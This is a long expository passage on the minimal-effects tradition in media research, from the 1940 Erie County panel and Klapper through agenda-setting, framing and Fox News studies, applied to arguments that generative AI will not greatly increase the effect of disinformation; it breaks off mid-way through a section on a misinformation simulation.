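# The minimal-effects tradition in media research and fears of AI disinformation

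## What the Erie County study and Klapper's review found

The minimal-effects view, also called the limited-effects view, holds that mass media rarely change people's opinions or votes by themselves and mostly reinforce what people already think. American researchers reached it between the 1940s and 1960 by studying radio, newspapers and magazines. Several scholars now draw on later versions of this view to argue that generative AI (software that produces text and images on request) will not make disinformation (false or misleading content spread to deceive) much more effective.

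The Erie County researchers and Klapper were writing against a popular belief that the media had almost unlimited power. Janowitz, Schramm and colleagues, in *Communication, Mass*, trace that belief to the propaganda of the First World War, the growth of mass advertising in the 1920s and the agitation of totalitarian movements in Europe. The theoretical version is called the hypodermic model, in which a message enters a passive audience like an injection and affects everyone directly and in much the same way. Later critics called the model a straw man, but the minimal-effects view developed as a denial of it.

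### The panel in Erie County

The founding study tracked the presidential election of 1940, in which Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat seeking a third term, beat the Republican Wendell Willkie. Paul Lazarsfeld, a sociologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet reported it in *The People's Choice* (1944). The second edition (1948) adds a long preface with further results. *H επιλογή του πολίτη* (2025) is the complete Greek translation of that edition.

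The researchers chose Erie County, Ohio, an area of farms and small industry between Cleveland and Toledo, because it was small enough for them to supervise the interviewers closely and its presidential vote had stayed near the national pattern for forty years. In May 1940 about a dozen local interviewers, most of them women, visited every fourth house and assembled a sample of about 3,000 people who matched the county in age, sex, schooling and car ownership.

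The researchers drew four matched groups of 600 from the 3,000. One group, the panel, was interviewed every month from May to November, the last time just after the election. The other three were control groups, each interviewed only once more, one in July, one in August and one in October. They were there to check whether people behave differently when they know an interviewer is coming back. To some extent, panel members did. They became more interested in the election than the control groups and voted at a somewhat higher rate than the county as a whole, but the interviews did not change how they split between the parties.

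All this effort bought something that ordinary polls, which question different people each time, cannot supply. The 1948 preface sets what 483 people said in October beside what they did in November:

| Intention in October | Voted Republican | Voted Democratic | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 215 | 4 | 10 |
| Democratic | 7 | 144 | 16 |
| Don't know | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Will not vote | 6 | 0 | 59 |

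Between October and November, 65 of the 483 people, about 13 per cent, changed in some way, but only 11 of them crossed from one party to the other. The rest had planned to vote but didn't, voted after planning not to, or had been undecided. Two separate polls would have shown little of this change, because the Democrats' share among people who named a party fell only from 42 per cent to 41 per cent.

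Interviewers could also track how one person's choice changed. Lazarsfeld and colleagues describe a young foundry worker, who they admit was untypical. He was undecided in May, favoured Roosevelt in July to please his grandfather, and switched to Willkie in August because he disliked conscription. He then lost interest, but on election day he voted for Roosevelt, partly under the influence of the men he worked with.

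### Reinforcement, activation and conversion

*The People's Choice*, the book on the Erie County study, distinguished three effects a campaign can have on a voter. Reinforcement strengthens a choice the voter has already made. Activation brings out a choice the voter was disposed to make but had not yet made. Conversion switches the voter to the other side.

To detect activation, the researchers had to estimate a person's disposition before that person had decided how to vote. They built an index from religion, economic position and place of residence, because Protestants, better-off people and rural residents leaned Republican, while Catholics and townspeople leaned Democratic. The index predicted the eventual votes of undecided people fairly well.

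Activation happened in steps. Campaign material first raised people's interest. Among those with middling interest in August, 21 per cent of the people who went on to read and hear more than average were highly interested by October, against 8 per cent of those who read and heard less. Interested people then looked for more, but even before deciding how to vote, they tended to take in material that favoured the party people of their background usually supported. Among people who had no clear voting intention in August but whose background suggested they would vote Democratic, those who saw and heard mostly Democratic material outnumbered those who got mostly Republican material by three to one.

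The Erie County study is the classic evidence for selective exposure, people's tendency to seek out messages that agree with their existing views. But the study attributed part of the pattern to where people lived and worked. A farmer read farm papers, which were mostly Republican, and a factory hand heard his workmates, so neither had to look for views he agreed with.

Later accounts of the book's summary table report reinforcement in a little over half the panel, activation in about 14 per cent and conversion in about 8 per cent. The reinforcement figure fits the chapter on reinforcement, where Lazarsfeld and colleagues write that half the people knew in May how they would vote in November, and then voted that way.

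Joseph Klapper, the communication researcher who did most to turn such results into a general doctrine, drew a sharper contrast. In *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, Klapper (1957) wrote that reinforcement in Erie County was about ten times as common as conversion, and that a more elaborate study of the 1948 campaign in Elmira, New York, had found a ratio of nine to one. Yet the Erie County figures, a little over half for reinforcement and 8 per cent for conversion, give a ratio of six or seven to one. Klapper doesn't show his arithmetic, but his higher ratio may come from counting "reinforcement, or constancy of opinion", which presumably includes a wider group of people who did not change.

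The label "reinforced" is a bigger problem than the ratio. It applies to anyone who supported Willkie in May and voted for him in November, whether the campaign helped hold that support or had no effect. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to know how each person would have voted without any campaign.

They did argue that the steadying was real, because party material gave supporters answers to awkward points. Democrats uneasy about a third term, for example, could tell themselves that a world crisis called for an experienced president. They also asked what would have happened if one party had controlled all the media, and pointed to totalitarian Europe, where such control could shrink an opposition to its most convinced members. On this reading, the low rate of conversion partly reflects two campaigns counteracting each other, and does not imply that either side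 could have stopped campaigning.

Later scholars went back to the Erie County data and found more movement than the book had suggested. According to a note by Nikos Demertzis, who edited the Greek translation, they found that 15 per cent of undecided Republicans who followed Republican media voted for Roosevelt, against 47 per cent of Republicans who followed Democratic media, with the mirror image among Democrats. This large gap is not a clean measure of media influence, because Republicans who were already warming to Roosevelt may have turned to Democratic papers. That doubt applies equally to the reinforcement finding.

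### Who paid attention, and to whom

Between May and October, the share of people with strong interest in the election rose from 28 to 38 per cent, and the share with none fell from 13 to 7. Still, in the book's best-known remark on the subject, Lazarsfeld and colleagues wrote that the flood of political material did not even get people's feet wet. They concluded that very little propaganda reached the individual voter, and that what did reach him was mostly propaganda he already agreed with.

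The 1940 interviews suggested that voters who switch parties are less thoughtful than steady voters, although political experts had long supposed that switchers weigh the programmes carefully as they learn more. The researchers tested this with a national sample of 2,000 in 1944. Of those who later switched, 38 per cent had told interviewers that they did not mind who won, against 21 per cent of steady voters, and 65 per cent saw no real difference between the candidates, against 46 per cent. They gave these answers before switching, so they were not making excuses afterwards. A friend's remark could sway such people one way and a radio talk could sway them back. The voters who were easiest to sway were among the least likely to be following the campaign.

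People who switched parties tended to move towards the preference typical of their social background. Of the 54 people in the panel who switched, 36 had started with a preference at odds with their background, and only 20 were at odds with it afterwards. The 1944 survey gave a similar result, with 22 of 36 at odds before the switch and 14 after. The authors acknowledged that these numbers are tiny, and were reassured mainly by finding the same pattern twice.

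Results like these pointed to the influence of other people. The researchers proposed a "two-step flow of communication", in which ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to less attentive people. Every social level had its own opinion leaders, who cared more about politics, talked more about it, and read and listened more than those around them.

The book's closing chapter explains why talk should persuade better than print or broadcasting:

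- It reaches people with no interest in politics, who would skip an editorial or a speech.
- It seems to have no purpose. The subject comes up over lunch, and the listener has no reason to be on guard.
- A speaker who meets resistance can try another argument, which a newspaper cannot do.
- Going along with a friend is pleasant in itself, and people trust a source they know.

Personal contact could also win a vote without changing the voter's mind. Six panel members who had said in October that they would stay at home ended up voting Republican. Each told the interviewers that a party worker had called at the last minute. In 1944, when a Democratic-leaning political action committee was working to get low-income voters to the polls, 17 of 20 such late voters chose the Democrats. These cases are good evidence that personal contact gets people to vote, but much weaker evidence that conversation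 changes minds.

The evidence for the two-step flow was thinner than its later fame suggests. The researchers recorded panel members' reports of getting information or advice from someone, but they never interviewed the opinion leaders themselves, which is regretted in the preface. Lazarsfeld set out to correct this omission in a later study in Illinois, which he and Elihu Katz published as *Personal Influence* (1955).

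### The limits of one county in 1940

Lazarsfeld and colleagues had good reason to call their generalisations preliminary. They had studied one county and one election. Both parties were old and familiar, and 77 per cent of the panel came from families that had voted consistently for one of them and kept up the tradition in 1940. Few issues divided the parties that year. The researchers wanted to repeat the work in elections with sharper disputes, and in local contests, where party lines count for less and voters might be more open to persuasion.

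The study also did not cover television. The communication scholar Maxwell McCombs argues in his foreword to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983) that several of the book's generalisations hold only for the years before television, when the vast majority of voters identified strongly with a party. The interviews covered seven months, and half the panel had made up their minds before the first one, so the study could not measure any part the media had played in forming those loyalties over the previous twenty years. Janowitz and colleagues similarly argue that early research as a whole kept finding small effects partly because its methods suited specific messages and short periods.

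The study's most serious limit is that its control groups allowed the researchers to measure only the effect of repeated interviewing. All four groups lived through the same campaign, because nobody could have kept a group away from it in 1940. The study could compare people who read a lot with people who read a little, but those people had largely chosen for themselves how much to read. *Reassessing the People's Choice* (2016) places the book among the classics that scholars often cite but seldom read, which may be why its ratios are better known than its caveats.

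### Klapper's generalizations and their exceptions

Klapper's 1957 article, which he developed into the book *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), took in a much wider literature: the election panels, wartime propaganda research, laboratory experiments, even studies of comic books. He wanted researchers to drop the idea of a "hypodermic effect", a phrase he credits to the Elmira book, and to treat the media as one influence among many. He offered five generalizations, which he called tentative:

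1. Mass communication is not ordinarily a necessary and sufficient cause of effects on an audience. It works among and through other influences, the mediating factors.
2. These factors usually make it a contributing cause of reinforcement. Klapper meant this to cover taste and delinquency as well as votes.
3. When mass communication does help to produce change, either the mediating factors are not operating, so that the effect is direct, or they are themselves pushing towards change.
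4. In some residual situations the media do have direct effects. People pick up a slogan, for instance, if they hear it often enough.
5. Features of the message, the medium and the situation also make a difference, such as repetition, the order of topics or the chance to act on what one hears.

Klapper's mediating factors include a person's existing opinions and the selective exposure, perception and memory that follow from them. He compared these to a protective net. Groups are another factor, because people join groups that share their views and stand to lose something by dissenting. Klapper cited an experiment by Harold Kelley and Edmund Volkhart, who found that people generally rejected messages that went against their group's norms, especially if they valued their membership. He also included opinion leaders, since they tend to be the most loyal members of a group, although he conceded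 that no one had yet documented that they favour reinforcement. Commercial media are a factor too, because they need to hold a huge audience and so tend to stick to what that audience already accepts.

The media can have a direct effect when the factors that usually mediate it are missing, mainly on new issues. People have no opinion to defend on a new issue, their group has no norm, and opinion leaders are not ready to lead. Klapper reported that the media, though weak at converting people, were "quite effective" at forming opinions on such issues. Similarly, Kelley and Volkhart also found that a message against the group's norms did better when the issue mattered little to the group, or the group mattered little to the person. Klapper suspected that this also explained why the media can teach people facts without changing the attitudes those facts bear on, since people may not notice the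 connection. He proposed an experiment in which one audience would hear only the facts and another would also hear what they implied. He predicted that the second audience would be more inclined to reject the facts themselves.

In other cases the mediating factors are active and favour change. Wilbert McKeachie found that students who discovered they had misjudged their group's attitude towards Black Americans mostly moved towards the group's real position, which the message also recommended. German soldiers in the Second World War became receptive to American propaganda only when their units fell apart. People whose groups push them towards opposing views are open to messages from both sides, and Klapper expected their opinions to be unstable rather than permanently changed.

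Klapper agreed that unopposed propaganda was widely effective. He explained it as a special case in which the media and nearly all the mediating factors work in the same direction, and he thought such a monopoly could exist only for views that already had overwhelming support. This is hard to reconcile with the European example in *The People's Choice*. A dictatorship can silence its opponents by force, so the lack of opposition there is not evidence of overwhelming support.

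The third generalization also has a problem. If the media change someone's mind, the mediating factors were either absent or favourable, and it is hard to think of a case that fits neither description. Klapper partly admitted this when he wrote that his scheme "predicts" the known findings only after the fact. It becomes a real prediction when a researcher specifies beforehand which factors are present and whether they favour or oppose the change.

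He also limited his claim more than the phrase "minimal effects" suggests. His claim about persuasion covered the short-term effects that campaigns aim for, and excluded the slow building of values and the marketing goals of most advertising. He warned that his own approach could lead researchers to go overboard in "blindly minimizing the effects and potentialities of mass communication". Six years later his summary was blunter. By then he was director of social research at the broadcaster CBS, which had an obvious interest in what such research concluded. In *Mass Communication Research*, his presidential address to the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Klapper (1963) told his colleagues that their field had asserted "over and over" that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover".

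## Agenda-setting, framing and other challenges to minimal effects

By the 1970s a growing number of researchers thought the Columbia studies had asked too narrow a question. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues had asked whether a few months of campaigning changed people's votes, and found that it seldom did. But a newspaper that changes no votes may still affect which problems its readers worry about, which side of a problem they think of first, and which policies they hear of. Interviews held between May and November that deal mainly with voting intentions will miss most of these effects.

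### What people think about

Agenda-setting is the media's influence on which issues people consider important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press is often unsuccessful in telling people what to think but "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about.

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested the idea in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered voters who had not yet settled on a candidate which problems the government should do something about. They also measured how much attention each issue got in the newspapers, news magazines and network broadcasts that served the town. The voters and the media ranked the issues almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the stories given the most prominence. However, the comparison covered only five main issues, among them foreign policy and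 law and order. Later studies mostly found weaker but still substantial correlations. McCombs says the vast majority are 0.50 or higher, and cites 0.78 for news-magazine coverage and Gallup polls across the 1960s.

The Chapel Hill correlation between media coverage and voters' priorities doesn't show that one influenced the other, or in which direction. Editors may cover what their readers already worry about, or events may affect both, since a riot gets front-page coverage and also frightens people who never read a newspaper. The study also pooled the answers of all 100 voters, so their combined ranking could match the media's even if few individuals shared the priorities of the paper they read.

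Researchers can test the direction of influence by altering the news and seeing whether people's priorities follow. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, for what they described as research on how people evaluate the news. Over four days, participants watched what they believed were recordings of the previous evening's network broadcast, but the researchers had replaced some stories with old ones about a chosen problem. Participants rated the importance of various national problems on the first day and again a full day after the last broadcast.

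In the first experiment, in November 1980, 13 people saw about 18 minutes of stories on weaknesses in American defence, and 15 saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second out of eight problems among those who saw the stories and stayed in the same position in the other group. In the second experiment, in February 1981, 44 people watched news weighted towards defence, pollution or inflation. Pollution rose from fifth to second among the people who saw stories about it, and defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw defence stories. Inflation's position didn't change, probably because participants had already given it an average of 18.5 points out of 20.

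These groups were very small, and the researchers assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, rather than individuals, to each version of the news. The second experiment had only nine sessions, and viewers sometimes chatted during them. Still, random assignment rules out the possibility that worry about defence produced the coverage of defence. Iyengar and colleagues could also cite Michael MacKuen's finding that public concern about civil rights, Vietnam, crime and inflation rose and fell with news coverage over two decades.

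The same experiments showed signs of priming, in which the issues in the news become the standards by which people judge a leader. In the second experiment, opinions of President Carter's record on defence correlated at 0.88 with opinions of his overall performance among people who had seen the defence stories, compared with 0.53 among the rest. The first experiment found a smaller gap, and for judgements of Carter's competence the difference was in the opposite direction. If priming is real, a week of stories about a president's weak point can lower his standing even if nobody changes their mind about how he handled it. The distinction between "what to think" and "what to think about" would then be much less clear than Cohen's phrase implies.

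Viewers who listed more objections to the stories raised their estimate of the problem's importance less, and politically knowledgeable viewers objected most. This fits Klapper's view that existing opinions help protect people from media influence, but that protection was weaker when the message was about importance and did not openly argue for a side.

### How an issue is presented

Agenda-setting research began with which issues get attention and gradually widened to include which features of an issue get attention. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes this as a move towards the study of framing. Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out more than others.

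Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997) showed students one of two local television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One report treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan speak. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) varied the wording of a survey question about whether to allow a hate group to hold a rally. When the question stressed free speech, 85 per cent of respondents were in favour, compared with 45 per cent when it stressed public safety.

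The forty-point gap, which seems far from minimal, appeared when people heard only one frame. Sniderman and Theriault also gave some people both considerations together, as they would hear them in a real argument over a rally. The two frames then largely neutralised each other, and people tended to take the side that fitted values they already held. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) later found that this depends on the frames' strength, since a strong frame could outweigh a weak one even when people heard both. An experiment with a single frame therefore measures roughly what effect a message can have when nobody answers it, a situation Klapper had set aside as a special case.

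### Gitlin's objection and Katz's reply

In *Media Sociology* (1978), the sociologist Todd Gitlin attacked the way the Columbia researchers had set up the problem. He argued that power is a standing condition that isn't visible in individual decisions, and that the media exercise it mainly by preventing or slowing change. On this view, reinforcing existing opinions was the media's large effect, but researchers counted it as "no effect" because they were looking for people whose opinions had changed. Gitlin also thought that studies of choice made the available choices look more meaningful than they were, since someone who picks Ford over Carter, or Pepsi over Coca-Cola, is still choosing from a list that others drew up.

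Elihu Katz, who had written *Personal Influence* with Lazarsfeld, answered this and other criticisms in a memorial lecture at Columbia. In *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*, Katz (1987) accepted that Gitlin had a point about reinforcement, but noted that it would be hard to test the claim that society would change faster without the media. He also asked how a theory of media that always protect the existing order could explain the feminist movement. Testing Gitlin's claim would require a comparison with how people would have behaved without the media. That comparison was also missing in Erie County, and it is even harder to get for a whole society.

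Historians of the field also charged that the hypodermic model was a straw man. Steven Chaffee, John Hochheimer and Jesse Delia argued that no serious researcher had started out believing in all-powerful media and helpless audiences, and that researchers in the Columbia tradition used this picture to make their own results look surprising. Whether an effect counts as "minimal" depends on the comparison, and almost any realistic influence seems small next to a model in which the media give everyone the same opinion.

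Katz agreed that the model had never guided empirical research. He took some of the blame for the belief that it had, since his doctoral dissertation had presented it as the source of the Columbia researchers' expectations. He insisted only that philosophers and the general public had widely believed the model. He also pointed out that several of the new theories of powerful media brought back the idea of an isolated, dependent audience. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, for instance, argued that people who fear being ostracised keep quiet and take their idea of majority opinion from the press.

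On the main issue, Katz still maintained that the findings about short campaigns were valid on the whole and that agenda-setting was compatible with them. He argued that agenda-setting reaches people as information, so they are less likely to put up the defences they use against persuasion, and that Klapper had already allowed for direct effects where those defences are missing. He similarly attributed the media's growing political influence to the decline of party loyalty. Katz was defending his own life's work, but his argument is a good one, because none of the agenda-setting results show that a newscast can turn a Democrat into a Republican.

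He was also right that Lazarsfeld had never regarded short campaigns as the whole subject. In a 1948 paper, Lazarsfeld set out sixteen kinds of communication study, covering effects from the immediate to the institutional, and wrote that short-term investigations could never trace how the media shape people's picture of the world over a lifetime. Lazarsfeld therefore hadn't overlooked long-term effects, but his paper didn't supply the missing evidence about them.

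### Campaigns that cancel out

The political scientist John Zaller challenged the short-term findings themselves. In *The Myth of Massive Media Impact Revived* (1996), he argued that media messages can have large effects that researchers miss, because opposing messages push people in opposite directions. If two rival campaigns each win over ten voters in every hundred, the election result doesn't change, and a researcher who looks only at the totals would conclude that campaigns have no effect.

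The Erie County panel showed a little of this cancelling, since the eleven people who switched parties in the last month produced a net shift of only three. But a panel can't detect opposing influences that cancel out within one person. If Democratic speeches kept a voter from being won over by Republican ones, he gives the same answer in both interviews and counts as unchanged.

Zaller's argument doesn't show that the hidden effects are large in any particular election. The net effect would be zero whether the two campaigns were equally powerful or both useless. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find a place where one side suddenly sends out more messages.

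### The arrival of Fox News

Fox News, a channel well to the right of the other American television networks, started in October 1996. Local cable companies added it at different times, often for reasons that had little to do with local politics, and by November 2000 about a fifth of towns with cable had it. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in towns where cable carried Fox than in towns where it did not.

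Less than one point sounds minimal. But most people in those towns did not watch Fox, and many of those who did were already Republicans. A town of 1,000 adults, with the averages from the study, shows how much this matters:

- About 560 of them vote, 254 for the Republican and 306 for the Democrat.
- The arrival of Fox on cable adds about 127 viewers, if a viewer is anyone who recalls watching in the past week.
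- If these viewers are a cross-section of the town, about 95 of them would not otherwise have voted Republican.
- If Fox wins over 3.4 per cent of those 95, the Republican gains about three votes, roughly one from a Democrat and two from people who would have stayed at home.
- The Republican share rises from 45.4 to 45.8 per cent.

DellaVigna and Kaplan ran this calculation backwards, from the shift in votes to the share of viewers persuaded. Their formula is

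*f* = (*t*² / *d*) × (shift in vote share) / (extra share of adults watching),

where *f* is the persuasion rate, *t* is turnout and *d* is the share of adults who vote Democratic. With *t* at 0.560 and *d* at 0.306, the first term comes to about 1.024, and 1.024 × 0.0042 / 0.1271 gives 3.4 per cent. The answer depends heavily on which towns they compared and on who counts as a viewer:

| Towns compared within the same | Shift in Republican share | Persuasion rate, viewers who recall watching in the past week | Persuasion rate, viewers with a full half-hour in a weekly diary |
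|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional district | 0.42 points | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| County | 0.69 points | 8.3% | 28.3% |

The diary figures are higher because the diary records far fewer viewers, so the same shift is divided among fewer people. If casual viewers were also affected, the lower figures are closer to the truth. "Persuasion" here also includes getting sympathetic people to vote. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that such mobilisation could account for anything from a sixth of the effect to all of it. In Lazarsfeld's terms, Fox may have worked largely by activation, with much less conversion than "persuasion" implies.

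The effect does not appear in the raw figures, where the Republican share rose by 5.9 points in towns with Fox and by 7.1 points in towns without it. It appears once the economists give larger towns more weight and compare similar towns in the same area. An earlier draft, which gave every town equal weight and included some with unreliable data, found no effect. There are good reasons to believe the later version despite this discrepancy. The towns that would get Fox showed no unusual Republican trend in the elections before the channel existed, and Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found an effect of about the same size with a different dataset.

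DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News raised the Republican vote share nationally by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. A gain of 0.15 points there would be about 9,000 votes. Florida was not among the 28 states in the study, so this figure is an extrapolation, but the gain would have exceeded Bush's margin unless Fox's effect was far smaller in Florida than elsewhere.

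Whether Fox News had a small effect in 2000 depends on what "small" means. Katz collected several meanings that researchers had given to a "powerful" effect, including a slight influence on many people, a strong influence on a few, and a small shift among a few people that has large consequences. The Fox News effect probably fits the last of these. It also fits the minimal-effects view, taken literally, because most viewers who were not already voting Republican did not start. Estimates of the share who did range from about 3 to 28 percent. The media can decide an election even if they rarely change votes.

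### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

DellaVigna and Kaplan could not tell from the town figures whether Fox viewers responded to slanted reporting or simply to more coverage of subjects that favour Republicans, such as national security, which would be a form of agenda-setting. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied this more directly in late 2020. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), they recruited roughly 800 regular Fox viewers, 92 per cent of whom called themselves Republicans, paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and quizzed them regularly on what they had seen.

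These committed partisans were watching a channel that most of them would have expected to dislike. If selective perception worked as well as Klapper thought, they should have dismissed what they heard, or even hardened against it. Instead, according to Poliscidata's summary of the published results, *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, after a month they had learned a good deal about the subjects CNN covered and their attitudes on those subjects had become more moderate. The researchers attribute much of this to "partisan coverage filtering", which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, explains as networks choosing what to report according to whether it helps their side. Fox viewers had missed some of these facts because Fox had not reported them, not because the viewers had rejected them.

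This result challenges the minimal-effects account of selective perception, which did little to limit the influence of a month of unfamiliar information. It supports the account of selective exposure, which was strong enough that the researchers had to pay people to overcome it, something nobody does outside an experiment.

In 2005 Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan gave randomly chosen people in Virginia free subscriptions to either the left-leaning *Washington Post* or the right-leaning *Washington Times*. Both groups reported voting more Democratic than people who got neither paper, although the difference for the *Times* group could have been due to chance. The researchers suspected that this was because both papers had informed readers of recent Republican scandals. But DellaVigna and Kaplan report that the experiment found little sign that either paper had increased its readers'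 knowledge, which makes that explanation hard to accept as it stands.

### Would more choice bring minimal effects back?

When Iyengar and his colleagues were editing newscasts for their experiments in 1980, Americans who turned on the television in the early evening had little to watch except the news. In *A New Era of Minimal Effects?* (2008), Lance Bennett and Iyengar argued that this captive audience had disappeared. With hundreds of channels and the internet, people who dislike politics can avoid it, while people who like it can choose sources they agree with. They predicted that news would therefore mostly reach people who were already convinced, and that researchers would again find little except reinforcement of existing views.

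In a 2010 reply, Lance Holbert, Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason objected that Bennett and Iyengar treated a change of opinion as the only real effect, when persuasion can also form or strengthen opinions. They doubted that people who seek out news they agree with also avoid news they disagree with. They also argued that people who choose a message may think about it harder than a captive audience would, which tends to make its influence last longer.

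Evidence from cable news partly supports both sides. DellaVigna and Kaplan found a smaller Fox News effect in towns with more cable channels, roughly as Bennett and Iyengar would expect. But the channel's effect on presidential elections grew between 2000 and 2008, when viewers' choices were expanding fast. Martin and Yurukoglu attribute this growth to the channel gaining viewers and becoming more conservative.

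The audience is also more mixed than the prediction implies. *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) used viewing records instead of people's memories of what they watched. According to Poliscidata's summary, about one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and few of those who watch their own side's channel also watch the other side's. Yet weak partisans, independents and supporters of the opposing party make up more than half of the audience, and many of these viewers have no firm loyalty for the channel to reinforce.

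Media effects need not be minimal even when viewers choose a channel because they agree with it. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that cable news could explain an increase in polarisation about as large as the one in the American public over those eight years, and that this depends on viewers' taste for like-minded news. Selective exposure, which Klapper had counted among the things that protect people from media influence, here helped the channels move people further in the direction they already leaned.

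## The case that AI will not greatly increase the effect of disinformation

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, journalists and computer scientists predicted that AI would flood the public with convincing lies. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, 86 per cent were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that such fears are overblown. They responded to predictions that generative AI would produce more misinformation (false or misleading content of any origin), make it more convincing and tailor it to each reader.

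Simon and Altay returned to the subject after the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and reached the same conclusion about elections in democracies. They also responded to newer worries, such as the fear that voters will get wrong answers from chatbots or grow attached to AI companions that influence them. They think lying politicians and obstacles to voting threaten elections more than AI does, but they don't claim that AI is harmless or that governments should leave it alone.

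The papers' conclusion resembles Klapper's, but neither cites him or Lazarsfeld. Both rely mainly on modern experiments and records of what people read online. Simon and Altay mention the hypodermic model only as one that researchers gave up long ago, and they treat agenda-setting and framing as models of "smaller, indirect effects". This understates the findings of framing research in particular, which has found large effects when people hear only one side.

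The newer argument has its own evidence, so it doesn't share the weaknesses of the Erie County study. It also depends less on the social conditions of the 1940s. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) linked the old findings to a time when parties, churches and unions filtered what people heard from the media. Simon, Altay and Mercier attribute much of people's resistance to persuasion to how individuals think, which could persist without those groups.

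### Mercier's theory and the third-person effect

The psychology behind this argument comes largely from Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). Mercier argues that people check what others tell them by comparing it with what they already believe, looking at the reasons given for it, and considering whether the source has been reliable and means well. Suppose a video shows a candidate confessing to fraud. A supporter finds it implausible, wants more proof and notices that it comes from an unknown account. An opponent may accept it at once, but was not going to vote for that candidate anyway.

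People can still learn surprising things this way. They accept what geologists say about how continents formed because they trust the experts and the experts agree. In *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, Mercier told Freethink that he was not "claiming people are impossible to influence", only that changing their minds is difficult.

Experiments with more than 194,000 people in 40 countries support part of this case. According to Simon and Altay, participants were good at spotting false news, and they were more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. But the experimenters had asked them to judge whether the stories were accurate, which may make people more careful than they are when scrolling through a feed.

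The third-person effect, people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves, is one proposed explanation for why so many fear misinformation despite evidence that people are hard to fool. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, surveyed about 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States. Some 77 per cent thought people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they were themselves, and 18 per cent thought the opposite. This perceived gap predicted worry about misinformation better than the other four attitudes measured, with correlations of 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States. Seeing strangers as vulnerable predicted worry much better than seeing friends and family as vulnerable.

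These correlations are modest, and all five attitudes together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in worry. The typical participant had a university degree, so many participants may have been right to think they were harder to fool than average. In any case, explaining why people are afraid doesn't show that their fear is unfounded.

Altay and Acerbi cite the Columbia studies to support the view that the media can set the agenda but are unlikely to create such fears from scratch. News coverage may still have added to them. Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, found that 83 per cent of 1,000 American adults surveyed in August 2023 were worried about AI misinformation in the coming election. People who often followed news about AI were more likely to worry, especially if they got it from television. People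 who had used AI tools were about as worried as those who had not. The link between news and worry may reflect agenda-setting, although worried people may also seek out more news about AI.

### Supply, demand and attention

For AI-made misinformation to sway an election, someone has to produce it, voters have to see it, and it has to change what they do. Simon and Altay accept that people will produce it, and even assume for the sake of argument that people use AI only to make misinformation. But they think voters would not see most of it, because attention is limited and most people get their news from a few familiar outlets.

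More misinformation is unlikely to have much effect, because people who want it can already find plenty online, usually for free, while good journalism often sits behind a paywall. Heavy consumers of misinformation tend to distrust institutions or to be strong partisans, and they go looking for it. Simon, Altay and Mercier similarly note that conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country but more popular in the more corrupt ones. A review by Ceren Budak and colleagues found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low and "concentrated among a narrow fringe". This is the selective exposure that earlier researchers found through interviews, now observed in browsing records.

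The argument is strongest for long-running subjects such as vaccines, on which believers have years of material to choose from. It is weaker for an event that happened an hour ago, or in a language with few news outlets. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where little else is available, but they see no reason why it should have more influence than authentic content even there. Demand can also grow with supply. If Martin and Yurukoglu are right about cable news, viewers who chose a channel because they agreed with it came to want more of the same.

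### Where "20 to 100 times" comes from

Simon, Altay and Mercier also put a number on their case. They wrote that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the scales. They took this from Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, which describes a simulation of 1,000 people reading news. The simulation produces an "information score", which rises when people accept reliable news and falls when they accept misinformation. On average it comes to

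score = 100 × [(1 − *m*) × *r* − *m* × *f*],

where *m* is misinformation's share of the news people see, *r* is the share of reliable news they accept, and *f* is the share of misinformation they accept. The starting values are 5 per cent for *m*, 60 per cent for *r* and 30 per cent for *f*. Putting other values into the formula shows how little misinformation counts when it is rare:

| Situation | Score |
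|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.5 |
| Nobody accepts any misinformation | 57.0 |
| People accept 62% of reliable news instead of 60% | 57.4 |
| People accept all the misinformation they see | 52.0 |

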